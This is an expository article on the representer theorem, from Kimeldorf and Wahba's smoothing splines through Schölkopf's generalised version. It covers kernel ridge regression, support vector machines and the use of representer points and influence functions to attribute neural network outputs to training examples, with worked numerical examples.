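# The representer theorem and its use in explaining neural network outputs through training examples

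## Regularised fitting, kernels and the last layer of a network

According to the representer theorem, a fitted function is, under certain conditions, a weighted sum of similarities to the data points used to fit it. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applies this form to the last layer of a neural network to explain the network's outputs. Each output score splits into one contribution per training example, so someone trying to understand a score can look up the examples that contribute most.

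A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them from examples, each usually an input paired with its correct answer. If a trained network mistakes a fox for a dog, the cause may be, for example, that a few foxes in the training data were mislabelled or that too few were shown in snow. Finding the responsible examples is called data attribution. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) define it as measuring the influence of each training entity on some behaviour of the model.

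Calling a training example "responsible" for a network's output can mean two things. It can mean that the example receives a share of the output when the total is divided among the examples, or that the output would be different if the network had never trained on that example. If a training set contains the same photograph twice, a fair division gives the two copies equal shares, which may be large. Removing one copy may still change the output very little, because the other remains.

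The literature treats attribution scores both as shares of a total and as the effects of removing examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, write of apportioning credit and blame, which suggests shares, although most of the methods they survey measure the effect of removing an example. Cherian's reading-group slides, *Data Attribution*, put game-theoretic attribution and predictive attribution in separate categories. The standard game-theoretic scheme is the Shapley value, and *Data Shapley in One Training Run* points out that its scores add up to the total, so each one is a share of it. These categories overlap, since the Shapley value of an example is an average of removal effects over all subsets of the training set. *Integrated Influence* (2025) also departs from removing one example at a time, but does so by measuring influence relative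 to a whole baseline dataset.

Representer values measure each training example's share of a model's output, not how the output would change if the example were removed. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of networks that recognise individual animals, therefore uses them only to measure how strongly each animal's pictures contribute to what the network has learned. To measure the effect of removing an animal, the study deletes all of that animal's pictures and refits a small classifier on the network's features.

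### Fitting with a penalty

A loss function $L$ measures how far the model's output on an example is from the correct answer. The training loss is the average of $L$ over the $n$ training examples. Minimising only the training loss can cause overfitting, in which the model fits chance patterns in its training set and does badly on new inputs. This is a real risk for large networks, which Hammoudeh and Lowd note can reach near-zero training loss even on a large set of random labels.

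The usual remedy is a penalty on the size of the parameters $\theta$. Regularised empirical risk minimisation means choosing the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta) + \lambda \|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters and $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. For neural networks this penalty has the name weight decay, because it shrinks every weight a little at each step of training. (Some writers use $\lambda/2$ in place of $\lambda$, which moves a factor of two through all the later formulas.)

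A toy model with one parameter $\theta$ and output $\theta x$ shows the effect. It is trained on ten examples, all with $x = 1$; nine have the target 1 and one has the target 0. The loss is the squared error $(y - \theta x)^2$. Without a penalty, the best $\theta$ is 0.9, the average of the targets. With $\lambda = 0.25$ it is $0.9/1.25 = 0.72$. The penalty moves the output towards zero, and a larger $\lambda$ moves it further.

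The gradient of a quantity is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the objective. A stationary point is a set of parameters at which that gradient is zero. The toy model has only one, at 0.72, where the slopes of the training loss ($-0.36$) and the penalty ($+0.36$) cancel. The 2018 result for networks relies on the same cancellation. A deep network's objective can have many stationary points, and Yeh and colleagues describe finding the global minimum as difficult, if not impossible. A result that holds at any stationary point is therefore much more useful in practice than one that requires the global minimum.

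### Kernels and the functions they build

The similarities in the representer theorem come from a kernel. The definition in Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, begins with a feature map $\Phi$, which turns each input into a vector of features. The kernel is the inner product of two such vectors, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries:

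$$k(x, x') = \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle.$$

If $\Phi$ leaves the input unchanged, the result is the linear kernel. For $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (2, 1)$, it equals $1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 = 4$. Squaring the linear kernel gives another kernel, which equals 16 for the same pair. Its features are all the products of two entries, $(1, 2, 2, 4)$ for $a$ and $(4, 2, 2, 1)$ for $b$, and their inner product is also 16. Kernels are convenient because they give this inner product without writing out the features, so evaluating one can take little computation even when the feature space is very large or infinite-dimensional.

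The Gaussian kernel has an infinite-dimensional feature space of this kind. Its formula is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With $\sigma = 1$, the vectors $a$ and $b$ have a squared distance of 2 and a similarity of $e^{-1}$, about 0.37. Now take a far-off vector $c = (10, 5)$, which points the same way as $b$ but is five times as long. The linear kernel makes $c$ five times as similar to $a$ as $b$ is, with a value of 20. The Gaussian kernel gives about $3 \times 10^{-20}$. So "similar" means whatever the kernel makes it mean, and under a linear kernel a long vector can be highly similar to almost anything that points roughly its way.

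The Gram matrix $K$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of training points. For $a$ and $b$ under the linear kernel, it has 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. A symmetric function $k$ is a kernel exactly when every Gram matrix it produces is positive definite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j K_{ij} \geq 0$ for any numbers $c_i$.

Each kernel also comes with its own space of functions. Fix a point $x$ and let the other argument vary: the result, $k(x, \cdot)$, is a function that records how similar every input is to $x$. Take all weighted sums of such functions, for any choice of points, and define the inner product of $k(x, \cdot)$ and $k(x', \cdot)$ to be $k(x, x')$. Adding the limits of convergent sequences completes the space, and the outcome is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Its defining feature is the reproducing property,

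$$f(x) = \langle f, k(x, \cdot) \rangle.$$

In words, evaluating a function at a point is the same as taking its inner product with the similarity function of that point.

The property explains why the norm $\|f\|$ makes a sensible penalty. Applying it at two inputs, together with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \leq \|f\| \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

Under the Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$, a function of norm 1 can change by no more than about 0.1 between two inputs that are 0.1 apart. Penalising the norm therefore discourages functions that change sharply between nearby inputs, as overfitted functions do.

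Regularised fitting in an RKHS has the same form as before, with $\lambda\|f\|^2$ as the penalty. The function space may have infinitely many dimensions, but the representer theorem reduces the problem to finding $n$ numbers. For the linear kernel, the functions are $f(x) = \theta^\top x$, the norm of $f$ is the ordinary length of $\theta$, and the RKHS penalty is weight decay.

### The last layer of a classifier

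A network that sorts inputs into classes usually ends in a linear layer. Yeh and colleagues split such a network just before that layer. The earlier layers, with parameters $\Theta_2$, turn an input $x_i$ into a vector $\mathbf{f}_i$, the last-layer features. The final layer is a matrix $\Theta_1$ with one row per class. The product $\Theta_1 \mathbf{f}_i$ contains one score, called a logit, for each class.

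Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Here it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability of that class, with 1 subtracted if the class is correct. An example that the network already classifies correctly with near certainty has slopes close to zero, so it has almost no further effect on the parameters.

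The feature extractor is a feature map in the sense of the previous section, except that it is learned in training rather than chosen in advance. The inner product $\mathbf{f}_i^\top \mathbf{f}_j$ is then a kernel. Holding $\Theta_2$ fixed and putting the penalty $\lambda\|\Theta_1\|^2$ on the final layer leaves a regularised linear fit, to which the classical theory applies. Yeh and colleagues see little drawback in the penalty, since weight decay is already common practice against overfitting.

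Holding $\Theta_2$ fixed is harmless when dividing a logit among the training examples, because the logit depends only on the final features and the final layer. It is a much stronger assumption when predicting the effect of removing an example. The features were learned from all the examples, so a network retrained without one of them would have somewhat different features for every input.

### Estimating a removal

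The removal effect of example $i$ is the change in an output when one retrains the model without that example. Hammoudeh and Lowd measure it on the test loss, call it leave-one-out influence, and trace the idea to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work on regression diagnostics.

In the toy model, removing the odd example raises the output from 0.72 to 0.80. Removing one of the nine agreeing examples instead lowers it by only 0.009, to 0.711. The 2018 method assigns a share of $+0.112$ to each of the nine and $-0.288$ to the odd one, and the ten shares add up to 0.72. An agreeing example's share is more than twelve times the size of its removal effect, because the other eight keep the output high when it is removed.

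Measuring removal effects directly is hard for a real network because it takes one training run per example, plus one on the full set. Training is also random, so two runs on identical data can give outputs for a test input that differ by more than the effect of removing a single example. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one removal effect to within $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs.

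Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a cheaper estimate from robust statistics into modern machine learning. Instead of deleting an example, increase its weight in the objective by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ and follow the minimum as it moves. The gradient must still be zero at the new minimum, and from this condition it follows that the parameters move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta)$ per unit of $\epsilon$. Here $z_i$ is the example with its label, $\hat\theta$ is the trained model's parameters, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. Deleting the example amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. For an output $s$, such as a logit, the estimated removal effect is then

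$$s(\hat\theta_{-i}) - s(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta s(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang wrote the formula for the loss at a test point and included the penalty in $L$. Deng and colleagues gave the version for a general $s$.

The gradient of $L$ measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters, and the gradient of $s$ measures how sensitive the output is to them. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples. In directions where the objective curves steeply, a small move would greatly increase the loss on those examples, so the parameters barely shift. They shift much further in flat directions. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. In the toy model, $H$ is 2.5 and the pull of the odd example is 1.8, so the estimate is $\frac{1}{10} \times 1.8 / 2.5 = 0.072$, against a true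 effect of 0.080. The estimate falls short by $1/n$ of the true effect, which would be negligible with tens of thousands of examples.

The Hessian $H$ makes the calculation slow. With $p$ parameters, forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations, and a network of a million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by solving approximately for $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta s$ once per output, then taking its inner product with each example's gradient. Even so, the calculation can take several hours for a single test input, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd.

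The derivation also assumes that the objective is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that the parameters are at its minimum. The estimate is good when both assumptions hold. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, which is a linear layer with softmax, on images of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training examples with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit and retrained without each in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Deep networks break both assumptions, and their Hessians may have no usable inverse. The common fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$, but the right constant is hard to choose without knowing the true effect of removing an example.

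The effect of removing an example also depends on how the remaining examples are weighted. In the toy model, retraining gave each of the nine remaining examples a weight of one ninth. If they instead keep their weights of one tenth, removing an agreeing example lowers the output by 0.024 rather than 0.009. Each removal effect is then about a fifth of the example's share, with the opposite sign, though this relation depends on all ten inputs being identical. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an influence score has a definite meaning only once one specifies the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data and the process of retraining. The paper tests this on a logistic regression for images of clothing, where the relevant quantities could be computed accurately. Ranking the training examples by their effect on a logit gave a significantly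 different order from ranking them by their effect on the loss.

This is relevant to current work on language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) treats both retraining for each example and inverting the Hessian as infeasible at that scale, and compares three approximations. The simplest replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which leaves only the similarity between two gradients. In the framework of Li and colleagues, gradient similarity corresponds to a single extra training step on the example, whereas the influence function corresponds to training to a new optimum, so the first is not just a rougher estimate of the second. On the clothing images, the rankings for these two processes were nearly uncorrelated.

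## 1970 to 2001: the representer theorem and its proof

The representer theorem comes from work on fitting smooth curves to noisy measurements. In the late 1960s the Mathematics Research Center in Madison, Wisconsin, had several leading experts on splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. One was I. J. Schoenberg, who had invented splines in the 1940s. George Kimeldorf was visiting the center, and Grace Wahba worked there part-time. Wahba had learned about reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces from the lectures of Emanuel Parzen, her thesis advisor at Stanford. She recalls in *Emanuel Parzen* (2018) that she and Kimeldorf realised they could derive Schoenberg's smoothing spline as the solution to a minimisation problem in such a space, and that the derivation would work for many other problems.

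### Smoothing splines

Suppose there are $n$ inputs $x_i$ between 0 and 1, with a noisy measurement $y_i$ at each. The smoothing spline of order $m$ is the function $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f(x_i))^2 + \lambda \int_0^1 \left(f^{(m)}(x)\right)^2 dx,$$

where $f^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th derivative. With $m = 2$ the penalty measures how much the curve bends. A straight line costs nothing, while a curve that swings up and down to pass through every point costs a lot. If $\lambda$ is small, the solution follows the data closely. If $\lambda$ is very large, the solution is close to the least-squares straight line.

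The candidates are all the functions whose $m$-th derivative is square-integrable, and no finite list of parameters can describe them all. Schoenberg had nevertheless worked out that the solution is a piecewise polynomial of degree $2m - 1$, which is a cubic spline when $m = 2$.

Kimeldorf and Wahba reached the same answer through a kernel. Wahba (2013), in *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment*, explains that the candidate functions form an RKHS, so one can replace each value $f(x_i)$ by an inner product, after which "a very simple geometric argument" gives the form of the solution. Yuan and Lee (2025), in *Grace Wahba*, write it out for the cubic case:

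$$\hat f(x) = d_0 + d_1 x + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i K_1(x_i, x).$$

The straight line $d_0 + d_1 x$ is the unpenalised part. The rest is a weighted sum with one term per data point, and $K_1$ is the kernel of the penalised part of the space.

The simplest example of how such a sum produces a spline is $m = 1$, where the penalty is the integral of the squared slope and only constants are unpenalized. Apart from the constants, the functions to consider are those that are zero at $x = 0$. Their kernel is $k(x, x') = \min(x, x')$, because the inner product of $f$ with $k(x, \cdot)$ is the integral of the slope of $f$ from 0 to $x$, which is $f(x)$. As $x'$ increases, $\min(x_i, x')$ rises with slope 1 until $x_i$ and is flat afterwards. A weighted sum of such functions therefore consists of connected straight segments and can bend only at the data points. For $m = 2$, each kernel function is a cubic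 up to $x_i$ and a straight line afterwards, so the sum is a cubic between any two neighbouring data points.

In *On splines and their minimum properties* (1966), de Boor and Lynch traced the minimum properties of splines to the geometry of a Hilbert space, in which finding the spline that passes exactly through given points is an orthogonal projection. Kimeldorf and Wahba extended this geometric treatment to noisy data. They first showed, in 1970, that a smoothing spline is also a Bayesian estimate whose prior is a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions). They published the representer theorem in 1971.

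The word "representer" in the theorem's name comes from functional analysis, where a function $\eta$ is the representer of a linear operation $L$ if $Lf = \langle \eta, f \rangle$ for every $f$ in the space. By the reproducing property, $k(x_i, \cdot)$ is the representer of evaluation at $x_i$. The term does not mean that a training example is representative of a class or of a model's reasoning, though a reader who meets it in the context of explanation may take it that way.

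In the general form of Kimeldorf and Wahba's theorem, an observation can be the value of $f$ at a point or any other bounded linear operation on $f$, such as an average over a region. *An Introduction to Model Building With Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Wahba, 2000) gives the example of a smooth map of female lung cancer rates in Wisconsin, fitted to one average rate per county, so each kernel term in the solution corresponds to a county.

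Either Kimeldorf or Wahba considered the result too trivial to publish; Wahba thinks it was Kimeldorf. They submitted it anyway, and the journal accepted it within three weeks.

### The theorem in its general form

Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola gave the version that machine learning now uses. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, start from a kernel $k$ on any non-empty set and $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$. The task is to choose $f$ in the RKHS of $k$ to minimise

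$$c\big((x_1, y_1, f(x_1)), \ldots, (x_n, y_n, f(x_n))\big) + g(\|f\|),$$

where $c$ is an arbitrary loss and $g$ is a strictly increasing function. Every minimiser then has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i k(x_i, x).$$

The theorem places only weak conditions on the loss, which need not be convex or even continuous. The loss also need not be an average of losses on individual examples, so it could depend, for example, on whether the output for one example exceeds the output for another. It may be infinite for some outputs, which lets it impose hard constraints. Labels are optional, and Schölkopf and colleagues include kernel principal component analysis, a method for finding the main directions of variation in unlabelled data, by making the loss zero when the outputs on the training points have variance 1 and infinite otherwise.

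Kimeldorf and Wahba had covered squared loss and hard constraints, both with the penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$, and Cox and O'Sullivan had extended the result to other losses in 1990. Schölkopf and colleagues believed they were the first to allow a general increasing function of the norm as the penalty. The theorem does not cover penalties that depend on something other than the norm, such as the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, and its conclusion is false for some of them.

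The theorem describes minimisers but does not guarantee that one exists. Take a single training point with $k(x_1, x_1) = 1$, let the loss be $-f(x_1)$, and let the penalty be $\frac{1}{2}\|f\|$. For any positive $a$, the function $a\,k(x_1, \cdot)$ has norm $a$ and output $a$ at $x_1$, so the objective is $-a/2$, which decreases without bound as $a$ grows. With the usual penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$ and a convex loss that is finite everywhere, exactly one minimiser exists. With a non-convex loss there may be several, each with its own weights.

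### The proof

The argument splits $f$ into two parts, one of which the training points cannot detect.

**Step 1: split the function.** Let $S$ be the set of all weighted sums of $k(x_1, \cdot), \ldots, k(x_n, \cdot)$. It has at most $n$ dimensions, so any $f$ in the RKHS has an orthogonal projection onto it. Write

$$f = f_S + v, \qquad f_S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i k(x_i, \cdot), \qquad \langle v, k(x_j, \cdot) \rangle = 0 \text{ for every } j.$$

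**Step 2: the loss does not depend on $v$.** By the reproducing property, the output at a training point $x_j$ is

$$f(x_j) = \langle f_S + v, k(x_j, \cdot) \rangle = f_S(x_j) + 0.$$

The function $v$ equals zero at every training point. The loss depends on $f$ only through its values at those points, so $f$ and $f_S$ have the same loss.

**Step 3: the penalty grows with $v$.** Since $f_S$ and $v$ are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem gives

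$$\|f\|^2 = \|f_S\|^2 + \|v\|^2.$$

If $v$ is not zero, $f$ has a larger norm than $f_S$, and therefore a larger penalty, because $g$ is strictly increasing.

**Step 4.** If $f$ had a non-zero $v$, then $f_S$ would have the same loss and a smaller penalty, so $f$ could not be a minimiser. Every minimiser therefore has $v = 0$ and lies in $S$.

A small example with the linear kernel shows the split. Let the only training point be $a = (1, 2)$ and let $f(x) = \theta^\top x$ with $\theta = (3, 1)$. The set $S$ contains the multiples of $a$, and the split is $(3, 1) = (1, 2) + (2, -1)$. Both $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ give an output of 5 at $a$, so any loss on the training point is the same for both. Their squared lengths are 10 and 5, so dropping $(2, -1)$ halves the penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. It also changes the output at other points, such as $b = (2, 1)$, where the output falls from 7 to 4.

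The proof also applies to local minima, because shrinking $v$ by any small amount lowers the objective. This is useful when the loss is not convex and the fitting procedure finds only a local minimum.

Step 3 relies on $g$ being strictly increasing. If $g$ is only non-decreasing, the penalty of $f_S$ is still no larger than that of $f$, but it may be equal. Dropping $v$ from a minimiser then gives another minimiser, so if any minimiser exists, at least one has the form given in the theorem, but others may not. In the extreme case, $g$ is constant and there is effectively no penalty. With a target of 5 at $a$ and squared loss, $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$ then both fit perfectly, but only $(1, 2)$ is a multiple of the training point. If a fitting procedure returned $(3, 1)$, no single weight on $a$ could reproduce both its output of 5 at $a$, which needs a weight of 1, and its output of 7 at $b$,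 which needs a weight of 1.75.

### Adding a part without a penalty

Many models add a constant to the output, the bias, and leave it out of the penalty. Schölkopf and colleagues cover this case in what they call the semiparametric representer theorem. Let $\psi_1, \ldots, \psi_M$ be a fixed set of functions, let $h$ be any combination of them, and minimise the loss of $f + h$ plus $g(\|f\|)$. Every minimiser has the form

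$$f(x) + h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i k(x_i, x) + \sum_{p=1}^{M} \beta_p \psi_p(x).$$

For a single bias, $M = 1$ and $\psi_1(x) = 1$.

Schölkopf and colleagues do not prove this version, but it follows from the original theorem. If $h$ is fixed at its value in some minimiser, the loss of $f + h$ becomes a loss on the values of $f$ at the training points, and $f$ must minimise that loss plus $g(\|f\|)$. The original theorem then implies that $f$ is a weighted sum of the kernel functions.

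The semiparametric theorem also requires the $n \times M$ table of values $\psi_p(x_i)$ at the training points to have rank $M$. Otherwise, some non-zero combination of the free functions would equal zero at every training point, and the data could not determine how much of it to include. A bias always meets this condition, and the straight line in a cubic smoothing spline meets it when there are at least two distinct inputs. Wahba notes in *Partial and Interaction Spline Models for the Semiparametric Estimation of Functions* that, under the same condition, the smoothing spline problem has a unique solution for every $\lambda > 0$.

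The theorem provides no way of dividing the free part of a model's output among the training examples, even though that part depends on the training data. If a model has an unpenalised bias of 1 and gives an output of 1.5, the kernel terms account for only 0.5.

### Finding the weights

The orthogonality proof establishes the form of the solution but doesn't give the weights. To find them, we substitute the sum into the objective, which leaves the weight vector $\alpha$ as the only unknown. The outputs on the training points are the entries of $K\alpha$, where $K$ is the Gram matrix, and the squared norm is $\alpha^\top K \alpha$.

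With squared loss and the penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$, the method is called kernel ridge regression. The objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\|y - K\alpha\|^2 + \lambda\, \alpha^\top K \alpha.$$

Setting its gradient with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{2}{n} K (y - K\alpha) + 2\lambda K\alpha = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad K\big[(K + n\lambda I)\alpha - y\big] = 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The equation holds if the bracket is zero, so it is enough to solve

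$$(K + n\lambda I)\,\alpha = y.$$

This system always has exactly one solution, because adding $n\lambda$ to the diagonal of a positive definite matrix makes it invertible. Moving $K\alpha$ to the other side gives $n\lambda\alpha = y - K\alpha$, or for each example

$$\alpha_i = \frac{y_i - f(x_i)}{n\lambda}.$$

The weight of an example is its residual, the gap between target and output, divided by $n\lambda$. The weight therefore grows in magnitude with the error and is zero when the model fits the example exactly.

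Take two training points with

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = (1, -1), \qquad \lambda = 0.25.$$

Here $n\lambda = 0.5$, so the equations are $1.5\alpha_1 + 0.5\alpha_2 = 1$ and $0.5\alpha_1 + 1.5\alpha_2 = -1$. The weights are 1 and $-1$. The output at the first training point is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which leaves a residual of 0.5, and $0.5 / 0.5$ is indeed 1. A test point with similarities 0.8 and 0.3 to the two training points gets

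$$1 \times 0.8 + (-1) \times 0.3 = 0.5.$$

The first example's share of this output is 0.8 and the second's is $-0.3$.

These shares depend on both the targets and the penalty. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the weights approach 2 and $-2$ and the test output approaches 1. The residuals and their divisor $n\lambda$ both approach zero in this limit. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.25 and both targets rise by 1, to 2 and 0, the weights without a bias become 1.5 and $-0.5$. With an unpenalised bias, the weights stay at 1 and $-1$, and the bias is 1. In general, an unpenalised bias makes the weights sum to zero, because the residuals sum to zero at the best value of the bias.

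A similar formula holds for any loss that is an average of differentiable losses $L(y_i, f(x_i))$. At a minimum, a small change to $f$ in the direction of any function $h$ must leave the objective unchanged to first order. Writing $L_i'$ for the slope of the loss with respect to the output at $x_i$, this means

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i'\, h(x_i) + 2\lambda \langle f, h \rangle = 0.$$

Since $h(x_i) = \langle k(x_i, \cdot), h \rangle$ and the equation holds for every $h$, it follows that

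$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i k(x_i, \cdot), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{L_i'}{2n\lambda}.$$

For squared loss the slope is $-2(y_i - f(x_i))$, which gives the residual formula again. This derivation is a second proof of the theorem for differentiable losses. It gives the weights directly and needs only a stationary point of the objective, not a minimum.

### Shares and removals in kernel ridge regression

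Statisticians who worked with splines also calculated the effect of leaving out an example, but they did so to choose $\lambda$. In 1974 Wahba and Svante Wold left out each data point in turn, predicted it from the others, and chose the $\lambda$ with the smallest average error. According to Wahba, computer time cost \$600 an hour, and the experiments used up the statistics department's computing budget for a month.

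For squared loss there is a shortcut that needs no refitting. The fitted outputs are $Ay$, where $A = K(K + n\lambda I)^{-1}$ if there is no unpenalised part. Wahba calls $A$ the influence matrix. If $a_{ii}$ is its $i$-th diagonal entry, the error at $x_i$ of the model fitted without example $i$ is

$$\frac{y_i - f(x_i)}{1 - a_{ii}}.$$

The formula assumes that the remaining examples keep their weight of $1/n$ in the objective. In the two-point example, $a_{11} = 0.625$, so removing the first point increases the error there from 0.5 to 1.33 and lowers the output there from 0.5 to $-0.33$.

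In the toy model with ten identical inputs, every removal effect was about a fifth of the example's share. When the inputs differ, as in the two-point example, the proportion varies. Leaving out the first training point, whose share is 0.8, lowers the test output from 0.5 to $-0.2$, a change fairly close in size to the share. Leaving out the second point, whose share is $-0.3$, raises the output by only 0.03. The weight of the first point falls from 1 to 0.67 when the second is gone, because fitting the first point no longer requires offsetting the second point's downward pull. The shares add up to the fitted model's output, but they can change when the training set changes.

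### Support vectors

Reproducing kernel methods remained a small niche until about 1996, when it became clear that they included the support vector machine, a successful method for sorting inputs into two classes. Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues had derived it geometrically, by looking for the boundary that separates the classes with the widest gap on either side. At a conference that year, Vapnik spoke just after Wahba. When he showed a machine whose solution was a weighted sum of kernel functions, someone at the back called out that it looked like Wahba's work.

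The connection is that a support vector machine minimises a loss plus the squared RKHS norm. As Yuan and Lee put it, maximising the margin is the same as penalising with that norm. The labels are $y_i = \pm 1$, the predicted class is the sign of the output, and the loss is the hinge loss,

$$L(y_i, f(x_i)) = \max(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)).$$

The loss is zero when the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The usual version adds an unpenalised bias, which the semiparametric theorem covers.

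The slope of the hinge loss determines the weights:

- If $y_i f(x_i) > 1$, the loss is flat at zero, so the slope and the weight are zero.
- If $y_i f(x_i) < 1$, the slope is $-y_i$ and the weight is $y_i/(2n\lambda)$.
- If $y_i f(x_i) = 1$, the example is at the corner of the loss, and the weight can take any value between these two.

The examples with non-zero weights are the support vectors. When the classes are fairly easy to separate, most weights are zero because most training examples are on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, but there can be many support vectors if the classes overlap heavily. No weight can exceed $1/(2n\lambda)$ in size, whereas in kernel ridge regression a single badly fitted example can have an arbitrarily large weight.

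For three one-dimensional training points, with the linear kernel $k(x, x') = xx'$, no bias and $\lambda = 0.1$, the support vector machine gives $f(x) = x$ and kernel ridge regression gives $f(x) = 0.236x$.

| Input | Label | Support vector machine: output | Weight | Ridge regression: output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 2.55 |
| 4 | +1 | 4 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| −5 | −1 | −5 | 0 | −1.18 | 0.61 |

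Only the point nearest to the boundary is a support vector. Leaving out either or both of the other two does not change the function, because any example with $y_i f(x_i) > 1$ contributes nothing to the objective near the solution. The solution is still a minimum without such an example, as long as the other examples keep their weights in the objective. The share and the removal effect are both zero for these examples, but they can differ for a support vector. At a test point $x = 2$, the first example's share is the entire output of 2, but a machine fitted without that example still gives 0.5, because the point at 4 becomes the support vector.

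Ridge regression gives all three points a weight, and the third point's weight has the opposite sign to its label. The output at that point is $-1.18$ and the target is $-1$, so the residual is positive. Squared loss penalizes this overshoot even though the predicted class is correct. At $x = 2$ the three shares are 5.09, 1.45 and $-6.07$, which largely cancel, leaving an output of only 0.47. A large share therefore does not imply that the output is large or that the model depends heavily on that example.

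The zero weights come from the flat part of the hinge loss, not from the theorem. With the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)})$, the solution is a sum over the same kernel functions, but the slope of the loss never reaches zero, so every example has some weight. The cross-entropy loss of neural network classifiers behaves the same way. To get a short list of examples, some later methods use a support vector machine to imitate the network.

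### What the theorem was for

Kimeldorf and Wahba wanted to fit functions, and the theorem made that possible in spaces where a direct search would never end. In Wahba's description, it was a key to fitting functions in an infinite-dimensional space from a finite number of pieces of information. The search for a function becomes a search for $n$ numbers:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; c\big((x_1, y_1, (K\alpha)_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n, (K\alpha)_n)\big) + g\big(\sqrt{\alpha^\top K \alpha}\big).$$

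Schölkopf and colleagues had the same use in mind. For the standard support vector machine, the sum already followed from the structure of the optimisation problem. They meant their general version for harder objectives, such as directly minimising a theoretical upper bound on the error for new inputs, where the penalty is a complicated function of the norm. As long as the objective fits the theorem, they wrote, one can "recklessly carry out algorithms in infinite dimensional spaces".

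The number of weights depends on the number of examples, not on the number of variables in each input. This was a great advantage for problems with many variables and little data. In the 1980s, Wahba reported that a program for fitting splines in several variables did well with up to about 400 data points on her department's computer. When the number of examples $n$ is large, the computation is still heavy, because solving the equations of kernel ridge regression directly takes on the order of $n^3$ operations and each new prediction needs up to $n$ kernel values.

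The usual remedy was to discard terms. Wahba (2009), in *Manny Parzen and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, suggests computing the solution from a subset of the kernel functions when $n$ is large, and Hofmann and colleagues recommend replacing a long sum with a shorter one that gives nearly the same function. Both approaches are sensible for computing $f$, but they would need further justification if each term were supposed to represent a particular training example's contribution.

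Different sets of weights can produce the same function, which hardly matters for prediction but is a problem for explanation. In the ridge regression above, the weights 2.55, 0.18 and 0.61 give the function $0.236x$. The weights 0.236, 0 and 0 give the same function, because the kernel function of the first point is $x$, but they assign the entire output at every test point to the first example. Both sets satisfy the theorem, which guarantees only that suitable weights exist.

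The weights are unique when the Gram matrix is invertible, as it is for the Gaussian kernel if all training inputs are distinct. With a linear kernel, the matrix cannot be invertible if there are more training examples than features, which is common for the last layer of a neural network. The formula $\alpha_i = -L_i'/(2n\lambda)$ still gives a single set of weights, because the slopes depend only on the fitted function. Other weights would give the same outputs, so choosing this set is an additional decision that has to be justified by what the slopes mean.

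## 2009 to 2023: which penalties give a sum over training points

The 2001 theorem of Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola states that if the penalty strictly increases with the norm of the function, every solution is a weighted sum over the training points. It leaves open whether other penalties have the same property. Many models use other penalties, often so that they depend on few features, so the answer determines which models the theorem can help explain.

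### The exact condition

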